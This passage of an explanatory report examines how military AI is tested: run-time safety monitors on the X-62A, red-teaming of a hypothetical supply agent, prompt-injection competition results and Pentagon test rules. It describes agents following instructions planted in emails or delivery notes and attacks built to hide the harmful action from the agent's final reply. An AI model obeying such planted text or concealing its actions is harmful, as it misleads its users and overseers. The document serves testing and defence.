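|---|---|---|
| Untrusted controller | Machine-learning agent | Language model |
| Monitor | Safety system with over 200 limits | Token check and stock check |
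| Fallback | Stabilise the aircraft and hand over to the safety pilot | Hold the order and pass it to a clerk |
| Switching rule | Disconnect the agent near a limit | Release only with a valid token and enough stock left |

Engineers had proven the safety trips in the late 1990s, and the trips stayed the same when the aircraft received new computers for machine learning. The team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across the 21 flights. Few test results for the agents could have stayed current through so many changes, so a safety system that didn't depend on the agents was especially valuable.

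The flights provide much weaker evidence that the agents themselves were safe. Kohler reports that the safety pilots never had to use their switch during the dogfights, but does not report how many automatic safety trips occurred. Even 21 flights without any failure would show with 95% confidence only that the chance of failure per flight was below about 13%. That calculation also assumes the software stayed the same, but it kept changing.

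Tight restrictions on the flights also help make such tests safe. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a hazard analysis for a flight test of a neural network controller, assumes clear weather, planned scenarios and a minimum altitude high enough to rule out hitting the ground. The team would also simulate every scenario first. A safety claim based on that analysis would not extend to a flight at low altitude in cloud.

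Singletary and colleagues tested their own run-time limits on the X-62A more directly. The limits covered g-forces, altitude and the boundaries of a permitted area. All of them held in 14 tests over five flights, including when pilots deliberately tried to break them. The software blends the pilot's commands with a backup manoeuvre and gives the backup more weight as the aircraft nears a limit, so there is no abrupt switch between them.

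A pilot trying to break the limits is a reasonable substitute for a faulty agent, because the software applies the same checks to commands from either. On their own, 14 successes are consistent with a failure rate of up to 19%. The mathematical proof is stronger evidence. It covers any sequence of commands but assumes that the model of the aircraft is accurate, which the flights help to check. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a related system supervising a neural network, but in a simulated X-62A. The Air Force Test Center has since used the X-62A to test safety rules that stop autonomous aircraft from breaking limits set by their users.

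### What the limits cost

A cautious monitor sometimes blocks actions that would have been safe. The reserve rule would hold an order for 35 of a depot's 50 batteries even if a delivery of 200 were due within the hour. On a fighter aircraft, wide safety margins can prevent manoeuvres a pilot needs in combat, which is one reason to blend commands near a limit.

Some tasks have no safe fallback. Holding an order for spare tyres usually does little harm, but the same delay could kill someone if the order is for blood at a field hospital. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that most run-time assurance checks the safety of the vehicle, such as whether it will hit something. Its approach also checks whether the mission can still be completed after a command, for example whether enough of a limited budget would be left to reach the remaining checkpoints.

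Combat aircraft may also lose their current fallback, the pilot on board. DARPA (2026) announced in July that AI agents were flying modified standard F-16s, with a pilot in the cockpit who can take back control by flipping a switch. The programme is meant to lead to teams of uncrewed aircraft under human command. Without a pilot, the fallback would have to be automatic or depend on a radio link. A fallback such as flying straight and level may not be safe under fire.

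Other rules are too vague for a conventional monitor. No formula can determine whether the supply agent has chosen a sensible substitute part, so an organisation might ask a second language model to check. Suppose the agent writes 500 draft orders a day, ten of them wrong, and the second model catches 80% of the wrong ones and flags 1% of the good ones. On average, it would stop eight bad orders a day, miss two and hold up about five good ones. That could be worth having, but the safety claim would again depend on a learned component. Testers would have to measure its error rates as they would a grader's, and the two models might make the same mistakes.

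## What red-teaming shows and what it leaves open

The supply agent's 2,000 test runs used only the kinds of request depots normally send, and nobody was trying to make it fail. Red-teaming is a deliberate search for inputs or conditions that cause failures. The US military used the term "red team" as early as the 1960s for people who modelled how the Soviet Union would behave (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, 2024).

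Unlike most software, agents are vulnerable to prompt injection. An attacker plants instructions in text that the agent will read, such as an email or a delivery note, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user.

### The procedure

A red-team exercise on the supply agent might go like this:

1. **Threat model.** The organisation decides who the attacker is, what they want and what they control. Here it is a contractor who writes delivery notes, can't log in to any military system, and wants fuel sent to the wrong depot.
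2. **Access.** The team may see only what the contractor would see, or it may also get the agent's instructions and the model itself.
3. **Effort.** The plan fixes the number of people, their skills, the days available and the number of attempts.
4. **Success criterion.** An attack succeeds if a fuel order for the wrong depot reaches the officer's approval screen.
5. **Record.** The team logs every attempt, including the failures, and the version of the agent it attacked.
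6. **Fixes and retest.** The developers repair what they can. The team then repeats the attacks that worked and looks for ways round the repairs.

The time testers have affects what they find. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined, crowdsourced testers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while two other efforts ran for six or seven months before release. Some testers with a time limit kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce, so harder attacks may have gone untested.

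What red-teaming finds also depends on what attackers can access, including the grader. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes two ways in which the developers of Beam, a language model, attacked their own training tasks. Some attackers could see the marking scheme and looked for ways to score without doing the work. Others saw only the task, which mainly helped expose ambiguities and missing information. The supply agent's testers could also give attackers access to their grader. An attacker who knew that it only checks for a recorded approval would soon try changing an order after approval.

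### One success and no successes

If the red team gets one fuel order for the wrong depot onto the approval screen, and a check confirms that the success was real, that is enough to show without statistics that the failure can happen. A report of no successes is much weaker evidence, because it shows only that this team found nothing with the access it had and the effort it made.

*What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Willison, 2026) describes Fernando Irarrázaval's challenge, in which people emailed a test assistant to try to make it leak a secret. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and none succeeded. If those emails were a random sample of all future attacks, the 3/n rule would put the success rate below 0.05% with 95% confidence. But the next attacker may be more skilled than any of the 2,000, or may know a technique that none of them knew. Willison seems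 right both to take the result as a sign that developers have made these attacks much harder and to advise against using such an agent where a successful attack could do irreversible damage.

### Why the success rate is not a failure rate

Suppose the supply agent's red team makes 3,000 attempts and 300 succeed. The team wrote its inputs to cause failures instead of sampling them from the depots' traffic, so the 10% success rate is not the chance that a real request will go wrong.

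To get from one figure to the other, the officer would need to know how often attacks will arrive. If one request in 10,000 were an attack as effective as the team's average, the depots would see about 18 attacks a year and two would succeed. But a contractor who found an attack that worked would keep using it and drop those that failed. The number of future attacks depends on what attackers want and learn, which a test of the agent can't measure.

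The rate also gives no upper bound on ordinary failures. An agent could resist all 3,000 attacks and still choose the wrong substitute part for an honest clerk.

### What repeated attempts do

An attacker usually needs to succeed only once. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success (q = 1%), an attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts, 63% in 100, and 95% in 300. One team could therefore correctly report "a 1% success rate" and another "a 95% chance of a breach" for the same agent.

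Real attacks don't fit the formula exactly. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) gives success rates on a prompt injection benchmark after one attempt and within 15 attempts. The middle column below applies the formula to the one-attempt figure.

| Model | One attempt | 15 attempts, by the formula | 15 attempts, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
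| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 37.6% | 20.0% |

The measured figures are lower, probably because some test situations are much easier to attack than others. Suppose a model is vulnerable in only a fifth of situations, and each attempt in those situations has a 15.5% chance of success. The average attack success rate is then 3.1% for one attempt, like Sol's, but only 18% for 15 attempts, because by then attacks have succeeded in most of the vulnerable situations and more attempts can't succeed in the others.

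Attackers who learn from their failures push the figure the other way, because their later attempts are better than their earlier ones. The formula is therefore only a rough guide, mainly useful for showing why results with different attempt budgets shouldn't be compared directly. Opus 5 did better after 15 attempts (2.0%) than Sol did after one (3.1%), and a reader who saw only the percentages would underestimate the gap between them.

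### Two public competitions

The largest published red-teaming exercise on agents ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Gray Swan, an AI security company, organised it with sponsorship from AISI and several AI developers, and offered $171,800 in prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the results. Participants attacked agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated deployments, in areas such as finance, healthcare and customer support, without knowing which model they were attacking. They tried to make the agents leak confidential information, pursue unauthorised goals, produce prohibited content or take forbidden actions. Automated judges scored the attempts, and human experts handled appeals.

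Every model in the competition failed repeatedly on every kind of target behaviour. The organisers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition. With one attempt per behaviour, the attacks worked on 20% to 60% of behaviours, depending on the model. Within ten attempts, they worked on nearly all behaviours for most models.

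*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up in which the attacker controlled part of one outside source, such as an email, a web page or a code file. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful. In nearly every scenario, it also had to keep the agent's final reply from revealing the attack.

| | 2025 competition | 2026 report |
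|---|---|---|
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | about 272,000 |
| Successes | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Models that nobody broke | 0 | 0 |

The models, the tasks and the definition of success all changed between the two competitions, so the similar rates per attempt do not show that security stayed the same.

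Within one competition, the success rate depends on what the organisers count. The headline rate for 2025 is 12.7% because it divides successes by user sessions rather than by attempts. In the later competition, participants asked the judges to score only 67,634 of their attempts, and 12.8% of those succeeded. Requiring the attack to be hidden also lowers the rate. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest success rate, at 8.5%, but it took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts. The 16% is more relevant to an organisation that cares more about the harmful action than about whether it is noticed.

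Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are to single-turn attacks, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Real attackers would usually know less. But a better attacker with the same access could exceed these rates, since skill made a large difference in this competition. The researchers found five families of nearly identical attacks that worked in at least three scenarios each, and four of the five each came from a single participant. The largest worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. If the participant behind it hadn't entered, the organisers might have thought the models somewhat safer than they were.

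The differences between models are more trustworthy than the absolute rates. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded least often, at a rate of 0.5%. Participants broke it in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main results, and broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Most models faced between 130 and 160 attackers, and the number of attackers did not clearly affect the success rate. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which helped with the analysis, argues in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that such comparisons can help users understand the risks of models they might adopt. The ranking goes out of date quickly, and Schneier's figures from July 2026 already concern newer models.

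### The charge of security theatre

In 2024, Feffer and colleagues argued that red-teaming was too loosely defined for governments and companies to rely on it as heavily as they did, and that treating it as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". Across six exercises and 104 research papers, they found no agreement on what red-teaming was, what attackers should be able to do or what a report should contain. All six exercises found problems, but only three led to published examples of the harmful behaviour. None led the developer to withhold the model, and it was often hard to tell whether the developer had fixed the problems.

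They still saw some value in the exercises, because in every case red-teaming had exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. As a remedy, they proposed a list of questions to settle before, during and after an exercise, which largely overlaps with the six steps above.

The later competitions address many of those questions. Dziemian and colleagues stated what the attacker could see and control, set success criteria for each scenario, counted both attempts and successes, and published the software for running the tests. Another laboratory can therefore repeat the procedure on a new model. This is a good response to the complaint that red-teaming has no fixed meaning, at least for this kind of attack.

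The study does less to address the complaint about what happens after red-teaming. The organisers gave each developer the attacks on its models, but the study does not track the repairs or set a success rate above which a developer should hold a model back.

Company reports are also still hard to compare. VentureBeat contrasts two results from 2026. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a robustness score of 0.963 against known attacks in one setting. Anthropic reported that an attacker who adapted to the model's responses succeeded in 31.5% of attempts across 129 browser environments. Subtracting OpenAI's score from 1 doesn't give a failure rate comparable to Anthropic's 31.5%, because the attackers were too different. Anthropic's result looks worse partly because its test was harder.

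A standardised red-teaming exercise can keep the same rules from year to year, but it needs new attacks. If every laboratory uses the same attacks, developers can train their models to resist them, and the exercise is no longer a search for new weaknesses. Dziemian and colleagues plan to repeat their competition with new scenarios and models for this reason.

### Whether a fix has held

Repeating a successful attack once after a repair proves little about the repair, because an agent may resist an attack by chance. When Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks, many failed against the same model they had originally worked against. For the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again.

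If an attack on the supply agent works half the time, it has a 50% chance of failing in a single retest even if the developers have changed nothing. Ten failures in a row would happen by chance only about once in 1,000 times, so the team should run each attack at least ten times before the repair and at least ten times after it.

The repair may also block only one wording of the attack and leave the weakness in place, so the team needs time to look for variations, preferably with some new members. Testers should also rerun ordinary requests, because an agent that ignored every delivery note would pass the retest but be useless to the depots.

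Old attacks are a poor test of a new model. In the reruns, none of the attacks that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL model worked on Claude Opus 4.5, although other attacks did. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. If the supply agent's supplier switches to a stronger model and all the old attacks fail, the organisation has learned that the new model resists attacks designed for a weaker one, but it still needs to search for attacks that work on the new model.

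### Red-teaming in defence

In January 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office announced the results of a crowdsourced exercise it ran with the non-profit Humane Intelligence. More than 200 people, including clinicians and healthcare analysts, tested three language models on summarising clinical notes and answering medical questions. According to DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare* (2025), the exercise produced over 800 findings of potential vulnerabilities and biases, some related to patients' demographics.

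This was closer to a trial with typical users than to an attack. The organisers asked volunteers to act out realistic situations with fictional patients, so the exercise could find problems that a clinician might run into without trying. But the public account doesn't include the number of attempts, the severity of the findings or a breakdown by model, and the organisers concealed the models' names. The 800 findings might be 800 different problems or, say, 50 problems that many people noticed. Officials planned to use the findings to build test datasets for evaluating future suppliers, and these may be the more lasting product. The office was also writing a playbook so that other parts of the department could run similar exercises.

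DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) points out that researchers have fooled AI systems mostly in laboratories, where they control the data and can see inside the model. DARPA's SABER programme is meant to find out how well such attacks work against equipment in the field, under realistic conditions. Its manager, Bastian (2025), told prospective bidders in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* that no organisation in the department had proper guidelines for certifying AI red teams.

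DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) describes a plan for a red team to attack a self-driving ground vehicle for nine months and then a drone for another nine. The team may combine physical objects, hacking, electronic warfare and inputs designed to fool a model. The organisers will give it different amounts of information about the target to see how much difference access makes. That comparison would be useful well beyond SABER, because most red-team reports describe only one level of access.

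Bastian's slides score the red team as

R = 1/(θ_P·P + θ_T·T + θ_C·C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, each on a common scale, and the θs are weights that add to one. Suppose the vehicle averages 20 km/h normally and 10 km/h under attack, so P is 0.5. If T is 0.4, C is 0.3 and the weights are equal, the denominator is 0.4 and R is 2.5.

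The programme's goal is to raise R by 40% between the first and last experiments on each system, which here would mean an R of 3.5. An unchanged vehicle would then look much easier to attack at the end only because the team had improved. The slides also propose 1/R as a stand-in for security risk. But 1/R is highest when attacks are weak, slow and expensive, so it would make more sense as a measure of resistance.

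SABER covers "discriminative" AI, which classifies or detects things, not language models. Its results are probably some way off. DARPA awarded BAE Systems a $3.9 million contract in February 2026 (SAM Daily, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, 2026), with a listed end date of January 2028 (HigherGov, 2026). Kitware (2026) announced its own two-year contract in May.

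For some military systems, adversarial testing is already compulsory. Paragraph 3.4 of DoD Manual 5000.101 concerns live fire testing, which examines whether a system survives attack and how lethal it is. The Department of Defense requires these tests to include several techniques:

- **Data poisoning:** tampering with the data that developers use to train or check a model.
- **Evasion:** deceiving the system so that it gives wrong results or fails to do its job.
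- **Interrogation:** querying the system to obtain information.
- **Extraction:** retrieving specific information or features from data using AI techniques.

The manual's definition of extraction would cover much ordinary data analysis. Security researchers usually mean something narrower, such as copying a model or recovering its training data by querying it, and a tester who relied on the glossary could miss these attacks. The manual's paragraph also names four techniques without setting a level of access, effort or success, so a programme could include all four at very different levels of difficulty. It refers testers to other Pentagon documents for procedures. The manual excludes generative AI, so none of this binds the supply agent's testers, though they could reasonably borrow the list.

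### Reading a red-team report

A certifier, an official who reviews the evidence before a system enters service, might receive this report on the supply agent. Four people who knew the agent's full instructions spent ten days attacking it. They succeeded in 300 of 3,000 attempts, all by exploiting three weaknesses. One weakness took 20 attempts to find, and the other two took several days each. The developers have fixed two of the three, and the fixes held up against repeated attacks and a search for variations.

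The certifier can act on the remaining weakness at once, for example by requiring a second officer to approve fuel orders until the developers repair it. The certifier can also use the effort figures to judge who might exploit a weakness. Almost anyone could make 20 attempts, but an attack that takes several days and inside knowledge probably requires a more determined opponent. That difficulty may not protect the system for long, because the first attacker to find a weakness can share it with others, who then need almost no effort. The retest results apply only to the version the team retested.

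The certifier should not put the 10% success rate into the officer's calculation of failures per year. The agent may also have had more weaknesses than the three the first team found. A second team can help estimate how many are left. Suppose it works separately on the original version and finds four weaknesses, two of which the first team also found. If every weakness were equally easy to find, the estimated total would be 3 × 4 / 2 = 6, one more than the five the teams have found between them. In practice both teams will tend to find the easy ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The agent probably has more than one undiscovered weakness, and those left are likely to be harder to find.

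## How operational testing of military AI works

Operational testing is meant to show whether a battalion that uses the supply agent gets the right supplies on time. A red team can expose weaknesses in the agent, and a proof can rule out unapproved releases, but neither shows this.

### What operational testers judge

Operational testers belong to separate organisations so that the people who build and buy a system do not evaluate their own work. Developmental testers, by contrast, work closely with the engineers. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) requires operational testers to use trained operators and a version of the system that represents what units will receive. The test conditions must include extreme environments and the threats the system is likely to meet during its service life. Testers judge up to four qualities.

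| Quality | Question | For the supply agent |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Can a unit accomplish its mission with the system? | Do the right supplies reach the right units in time? |
| Suitability | Can the unit keep the system working and use it safely? | Can newly trained clerks run it for a month on a field network? |
| Survivability | Can the system withstand attack? | Does it keep working through jamming and hacking? |
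| Lethality | Does a weapon do the intended damage? | Not applicable |

An agent that drafts excellent orders but needs a supplier's engineer to restart it every morning might be effective without being suitable.

The Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War) has a Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) who oversees tests of its most important systems. Congress set out the director's duties in 1983, in section 139 and two other sections of Title 10, and added live fire testing in 1986. According to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the purpose was to help field weapons that work in combat, regardless of their buyers' competing priorities. The director advises the secretary but also reports to Congress, which makes bad results harder to hide.

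Systems often reach operational testing and still fall short. In fiscal year 2025, DOT&E had enough data to judge the effectiveness of 11 systems, and found four effective, four partly effective and three ineffective. It found only three of 13 systems suitable, and the others had problems with reliability, availability, safety or training. The systems ranged from helicopters to payroll software, so these figures are not specific to AI.

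### The current procedures exclude most AI agents

The Pentagon's specific procedures for testing AI are in DoD Manual 5000.101, which took effect in December 2024. Paragraph 1.2 commits the department to testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems throughout their life cycles. But paragraph 1.1.b excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI and other advanced types of AI until test procedures for them mature.

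The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on examples with known answers, such as labelled pictures of vehicles. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, which trains a model to make a series of choices by rewarding good results. These exclusions leave out nearly every AI agent. The manual still tells testers to plan for hallucinations, even though these are usually associated with generative AI.

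There is no public sign that the Pentagon has closed this gap. DOT&E's web page on the rules, *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information*, lists the instruction and five related manuals but no supplement on generative AI. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* from DAU, the university that trains the Pentagon's buyers, shows no revision of the instruction between December 2024 and April 2026, although it does not list the manual separately. In March 2026 DOT&E announced plans to overhaul its test policy and manuals, which could still lead to a revision.

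Despite the exclusion of generative AI, a major system that contains a language model is still subject to operational testing under the law and the general instruction. Its testers have no official procedure written for that kind of component, so they have to adapt an existing one.

### The manual's procedure, step by step

The supply agent's testers could reasonably start from the procedure for supervised learning. It begins with four datasets.

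| Dataset | Purpose | For the supply agent |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Teaching the model; never for judging operational performance | Archived requests and the orders that clerks wrote |
| Validation | Checking how well the model is learning and adjusting its settings | Other requests from the same archive |
| Test | Judging the finished model; developers and testers share it | Requests that both sides use to compare results |
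| Independent test | Judging operational performance; developers never see it | New requests that testers write and withhold |

The name "validation dataset" comes from machine learning and has nothing to do with checking whether a system serves a real need.

The independent dataset does the most to prevent developers from tuning a model to its evaluation. It must share no examples with the other three datasets, represent real operations, and contain unfamiliar and faulty inputs as well as familiar ones. The Department of Defense also wants it to grow over time. One good reason is that a secret dataset becomes less useful once developers learn which requests the agent got wrong.

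The rule against using the same examples in training and testing is hard to enforce for commercial language models. The manual's remedy is to secure access to training data through the contract, but the supplier of a general-purpose model may refuse. Testers would then have to rely on requests written after the model's training ended.

Testers can then choose to test the model on its own. These tests may cover accuracy, security and bias, and must allow for the possibility that training twice on the same data produces two different models. Testers must also test the model inside the complete system, using the planned hardware and software, a suitable simulation, or another operational environment. For example, if engineers compress the supply agent's model to fit on a depot's own computer, results from the full-size version may no longer hold.

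Testers can recreate rare or dangerous situations by combining live (real units), virtual (people in simulators) and constructive (simulated forces) elements. A real supply officer could respond to a simulated missile strike on a depot without putting anyone at risk. Testers must first check that the simulation represents the system and its surroundings well enough.

Under the manual's human-machine measures, testers assess whether users can predict and interpret the system's behaviour, including outside the conditions it was built for, and whether they can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. Testers also count how often the system performs unintended tasks. The manual sets no pass marks, so each programme must decide whether, for example, catching 80% of wrong orders is good enough.

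Testers also have to define what would make the test adequate. One suggested criterion is how much the test data differ from the training data, since a test full of near copies reveals little. Another is how well the test covers the combinations of features found in real operations. For example, a supply test might include many substitute parts and many network failures but no request that involves both. In its review of 26 evaluations in fiscal year 2025, DOT&E judged the testing adequate in 16, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four. The reasons for the shortfalls included poor simulations, too little data, and test versions that did not represent what units received.

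Testing continues after fielding, so the programme's managers need a monitoring plan and criteria for when to test again, such as when a new data source is added. Testers have to support early detection of changes in the incoming data, and ways to disengage the system or return to an earlier version. The Pentagon's research and engineering office, USD(R&E), also argues for repeated testing, including after fielding.

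### What the 2025 guidebooks add

The Pentagon's two guidebooks on developmental testing help with some of this preparation. The February 2025 guidebook, on AI-enabled systems, advises involving testers while developers are still shaping the model and deciding how units will use it. A tester who saw the instruction "escalate appropriately" then could ask for something measurable, such as "send every fuel order above 5,000 litres to a second officer". By the time of an operational test, changing the requirement would probably mean changing the software and retraining the users. The guidebook leaves a fuller treatment of generative AI and reinforcement learning to later releases.

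The Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems covers a wider range of methods, including trying the software on a cheaper surrogate vehicle, searching automatically for unusual failures, and recording the system's internal decision-making as well as its actions. It also notes that when no human is in control, safety responsibilities move from the user towards the designer, developer and tester. The supply agent is outside the guidebook's scope, but testers could still use these methods on it.

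Both guidebooks give advice, mainly to developmental testers, and neither replaces the missing operational procedure. The September guidebook acknowledges that measures of how well people and autonomous systems work together are not yet comprehensive or mature. This is a serious weakness because an operational test of an agent depends on those measures.

GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, also recommended rules requiring early involvement of testers, repeated testing and continuing input from users. The Pentagon agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. In 2026, ExecutiveGov reported on "Mystic Depot", a government request for tools to test newly released models against mission-specific benchmarks. The tools are also meant to show whether people and AI achieve more together than either does alone, which few ordinary model benchmarks measure.

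### When officers trust the agent too much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly. In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) describe the bias as well documented and warn that language models may encourage it. A fluent recommendation with exact coordinates looks authoritative even if the coordinates are wrong. They also argue that if nobody has worked out how a model fails, users will learn to distrust it and may work around it.

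TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports a case of excessive distrust from an earlier DARPA test, in which a pilot switched off an AI assistant before it could help because he was convinced that it would endanger him.

Planting wrong drafts and seeing whether officers approve them is a better way to measure whether they trust the supply agent too much than asking them how much they trust it. Their answers would not settle the question, because an officer might report complete confidence and still check every quantity, or claim to be sceptical and approve 50 drafts without opening them. Testers could also plant wrong drafts during normal service.

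### A trial of the supply agent

Suppose the testers choose four factors that could affect the agent or the officers, with two settings for each.

| Factor | Easier setting | Harder setting |
|---|---|---|
| Request type | Items in stock | Items that need a substitute |
| Network quality | Steady | Drops out for several minutes at a time |
| Officer's workload | 50 drafts an hour | 100 drafts an hour |
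| Deceptive messages | None | Some delivery notes contain false instructions |

These settings make 16 combinations. Five sessions could cover every pair of settings at least once: one with all four factors easy, and four that each have a different factor easy and the other three hard. But if one session went badly, testers couldn't tell whether the conditions or chance had caused it.

They therefore run each combination four times, which takes 64 one-hour sessions. Eight supply officers work eight sessions each. Every officer spends four sessions at each setting of each factor, in random order, so that tiredness and practice do not coincide with the heavy workload.

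The testers plant wrong drafts at a rate of 2%, or one in each light session and two in each heavy session, for a total of 96. Planting many more would make officers unusually alert. The testers copy mistakes that the agent made in developmental tests, because invented mistakes might be easier to spot. Neither the officers nor the staff sitting beside them know which drafts are wrong, and a stand-in depot receives the approved orders so that no truck moves by mistake. Afterwards, a separate team checks the remaining drafts for the agent's own errors.

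The testers also record how many good drafts the officers reject, since an officer who rejected everything would catch every error. The results might look like this:

| | Light workload | Heavy workload |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts planted | 32 | 64 |
| Wrong drafts caught | 29 (91%) | 42 (66%) |
| Good drafts rejected | 5% | 1% |
| Discrimination score, d′ | 3.0 | 2.7 |

Psychologists use d′ to separate the ability to tell good from bad from a general readiness to say yes:

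d′ = z(share of wrong drafts caught) − z(share of good drafts rejected)

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, and a higher d′ means better discrimination. In this example, officers under heavy workload can tell good drafts from bad almost as well, but they approve much more readily, so they catch fewer errors and reject fewer good drafts. Requiring them to type in the quantity might help more than another lesson on spotting bad orders. If d′ had fallen sharply, a lighter workload or better information on the approval screen would look more promising.

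The officers should also handle a comparable set of requests without the agent, because even an agent with a 91% catch rate is of little benefit to the battalion if clerks working by hand would have sent fewer wrong orders just as quickly.

### What the trial can and cannot show

Only a trial of the agent and officers together, rather than separate tests of each, can show whether they fail on the same cases. Suppose the agent follows the false instructions in 10% of deceptive delivery notes, and officers miss 20% of wrong drafts in general. If these failures were independent, 2% of such notes would produce a wrong order. But the agent's covering summary may repeat the false instruction, and a busy officer may read only the summary. If officers therefore miss 60% of these drafts, the rate is 6%.

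The trial can also expose problems that nobody thought to include in a simulation. An officer might press "approve" twice when the network freezes, or clerks might start phoning the depot because the agent takes too long. Such problems are often worth fixing even if they occur only once.

The numbers are much weaker evidence about rare failures. The agent writes about 4,700 drafts during the trial. If there are no unapproved releases and every draft counts as independent, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 0.06%, or nearly 120 releases a year. But drafts in the same session may not be independent, because a failure that depends on the state of the network could affect all of them or none. If sessions are counted instead, 64 without a failure give an upper bound of 4.6% of sessions.

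The trial provides even less evidence about particular combinations of factors. The session type with all four factors at the harder setting contains only eight planted errors, so even if the officers catch all eight, their true catch rate could be as low as 69%. The overall difference between light and heavy workload is clearer, at 25 percentage points, but it has a margin of about 15 points either way. All the results come from eight people, who know they are in a trial and have not had six months to grow complacent.

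A larger exercise would reduce these uncertainties, but an hour of an officer's time costs far more than a simulated run. The testers can instead use thousands of automated runs to estimate how often the agent drafts wrong orders, and use the trial to estimate how often officers catch them. The Department of Defense encourages operational testers to reuse suitable data from developmental tests and military exercises. The testers must still check that the agent, the requests and the working conditions were similar enough across the tests for the data to be combined.

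### Two Air Force experiments with planning tools

The US Air Force has published more figures on AI planning tools than on most other military AI. Its Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) brought software developers and military operators together in Las Vegas for short experiments with prototypes. These experiments were not formal operational tests.

The task in DASH 2, held in summer 2025, was to match aircraft and weapons to targets. Developers watched crews work without AI, built tools around what they saw, and then compared human teams with teams that used the tools. TWZ reports that an algorithm took about eight seconds to produce ten plans, while the operators took 16 minutes to produce three. Some of the algorithm's plans would not have worked. An example of the kind of mistake involved is choosing an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud.

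The Department of War's official account is more favourable. According to that account, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, with accuracy similar to that of humans. In one case, 70% of a tool's recommendations were valid, and a single adjustment would reportedly have raised the figure above 90%. If a tool produced 6,000 solutions and 70% were valid, someone would still have to find the 1,800 bad ones, so the speed at which a tool generates solutions is a poor measure of how much it helps. The U.S. Air Force also collected data on performance, workload and teamwork, and said the findings confirmed that AI can speed up decisions while keeping humans central. Its summary does not include how often people caught the bad plans.

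In September 2025, DASH 3 brought together seven development teams and operators from the United States, Canada and Britain. They planned responses to problems such as an airstrike or a disabled ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the humans' plans. People typically took about 19 minutes to produce plans, while AI systems could do so in under one minute.

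The comparison favoured the machines in several ways. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) explains that the organisers deliberately took people outside their normal training and put them under stress. To avoid classified networks, they replaced familiar data with unclassified approximations. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the written briefing into a form its software could use. None of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

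Reporting the best tool's score also overstates the performance a buyer should expect. If seven equally good tools each had a true validity of 90% and each produced 30 plans, the best score would average about 97% by luck alone. The public accounts do not state how many plans the judges scored or whether they knew which came from a machine. Luck of this kind could not explain the gap between 97% and 48%, so the best tool probably did outperform these operators on these problems. The result does not establish that it would outperform an experienced crew on familiar work.

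DASH 3 also did not show that developers had solved the problem with cloud. The simulation did not fully include weather, so the organisers introduced airfield closures and delays by hand. One participant called some outputs "80% solutions" and said working with them increased her trust in the system. The published results don't show how reliably she could find the missing 20%, so they don't establish whether that trust was justified.

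### Combat aircraft and counter-drone trials

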